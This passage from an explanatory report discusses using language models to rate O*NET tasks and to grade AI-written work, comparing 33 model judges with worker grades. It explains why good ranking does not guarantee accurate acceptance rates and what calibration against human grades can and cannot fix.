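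Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, compared a model with people on a different question, whether a task mainly involves producing something or judging it. The model scored all 19,265 O*NET tasks. Four people scored a random sample of 200 without seeing the model's scores or each other's, and their average score correlated with the model's at 0.806. Gan also compared each person's scores with the average of the other three. Those correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.67, while the model's correlations with the same averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.81.

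A single model rating therefore predicted the other people's ratings better than a single human rating did. But a careful reader can mostly tell from a task's description whether it involves producing or judging, while whether AI can do the task depends on facts the description leaves out. Gan also had the model rate whether AI could do the tasks and compared the results with other exposure measures and with data on AI use, but the four people didn't check those ratings.

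### Judges that grade answers

Lyu and Thompson tested how well models grade finished work by comparing the grades from 33 judges with 4,501 ratings from the MIT worker survey. Each judge was a model with particular instructions and settings, so the 33 include many variants of the same few models. The main prompts gave the model the role of a worker in the relevant occupation with a certain amount of experience, so these judges were imitating workers as well as grading.

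Lyu and Thompson took each pair of answers to the same assignment that a worker had scored differently and checked whether the judge preferred the same answer as the worker, counting a tie as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The median judge scored 0.631 and the best scored 0.658, slightly ahead of the simple program that used only an answer's words.

The judges differed far more in how many answers they accepted:

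| Grader | Preferred the same answer as the worker | Average score compared with workers | Answers scored 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | | | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 3.23 lower | 3.0% |
| Best judge at ranking (a fine-tuned Qwen model) | 0.658 | 0.65 lower | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.545 | 0.12 higher | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.507 | 0.91 higher | 97.9% |

Lyu and Thompson explain how a judge can rank well and still get the acceptance rate wrong. Suppose a worker with paralegal experience gives five AI-written case summaries scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge gives the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two rankings match exactly, but the worker would accept three of the summaries without edits and the judge would accept none. A researcher who checked only the ranking would consider the judge perfect and wrongly report that AI can't write case summaries.

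A close match to the workers' average score also doesn't guarantee a similar acceptance rate. GPT-OSS-120B's average was within 0.12 points of the workers', but its acceptance rate was 17 percentage points higher because its scores were bunched around the threshold. When Lyu and Thompson chose the judge that ranked best on half of the tasks, its acceptance rate on the other half differed from the workers' by 10.5 percentage points on average. Choosing the judge with the closest acceptance rate instead cut the error to 5.8 points and barely affected the ranking.

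Improving how a model ranks answers can make it worse at comparing occupations. Lyu and Thompson gave a model trained on workers' ratings an example with real ratings, then had it score all the answers to an assignment together instead of one at a time. The correlation of its scores with the workers' rose from 0.214 to 0.263, but for occupation averages it fell from 0.254 to 0.087. A second set of tasks and workers showed the same pattern. With the answers side by side, the model mostly ranked them against each other, so its scores were less useful for telling whether all five were good or all five were bad.

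The workers' grades serve as the reference, but nobody has shown that they are right. If an AI forgets a discount and overcharges a restaurant customer, a server may still give the check an 8. A judge that recalculates the total and gives it a 3 would then count as too harsh. Some of Claude Opus 4.7's low scores may be cases like this. Random variation between workers probably doesn't explain the gap between 3.0% and 61.1%, because it should largely cancel out over 4,501 ratings, but the workers could share a bias towards leniency. Researchers could test for this by having several workers regrade the disputed answers with enough time to check every figure.

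### What calibration can and can't fix

To calibrate a judge, researchers have people grade some of the answers and use those grades to correct the judge's scores for the rest. In its simplest form, the corrected acceptance rate is

judge's rate for all answers + (people's rate − judge's rate) for the answers that people graded

Suppose a language model judge accepts 30% of 2,000 loan reports. Credit analysts grade a random 200 of them and accept 60%, while the judge accepts 32% of the same 200. The corrected estimate is 30 + (60 − 32), or 58%, compared with 60% from the analysts' grades alone. The judge changes the estimate only because its higher acceptance rate on the sample suggests that those reports were slightly better than the rest. This adjustment is useful only if the judge can distinguish the reports analysts would accept from those they would reject.

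In Lyu and Thompson's data, the language-model judges' grades helped very little. With weak judges, this correction made estimates up to 1.8 times as variable as using the workers' grades alone. Giving the judge less weight removed the added variability, but the best estimate was still only 4% less variable than using the workers' grades alone. Even after calibration, the judges explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' scores, so at best they could replace about 85 of every 1,000 human grades. Calibration brought the overall acceptance rate to within 0.1 percentage points of the workers', but so did ignoring the judge and predicting the workers' average for every answer.

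The 8.5% may understate how well the judges recognise good work, because only one worker graded each answer, and even a perfect judge can't predict that worker's quirks in grading.

A calibrated judge is most useful for roughly ranking many answers, for instance to choose which loan reports an analyst should read first. Averaging task ratings across models from several companies and generations can sort a long list into broadly more and less exposed work. Neither method is good enough to decide whether AI can do a particular task, and a calibration based on office work may not hold for legal work.

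A language model that grades finished work should be calibrated to domain workers, who know what a loan committee or a client would accept. For a model that rates what AI can do, it would be better to have an AI system attempt a random sample of the tasks, have domain workers grade the results, and adjust the model's ratings to match. Calibrating to predictions instead would spread AI specialists' misunderstandings of lending, or workers' outdated ideas about AI, over thousands of tasks. AI specialists would still need to set up the system being tested. Researchers would have to repeat the test when that system improves, and check the calibration again whenever they change the rating model's version or instructions.
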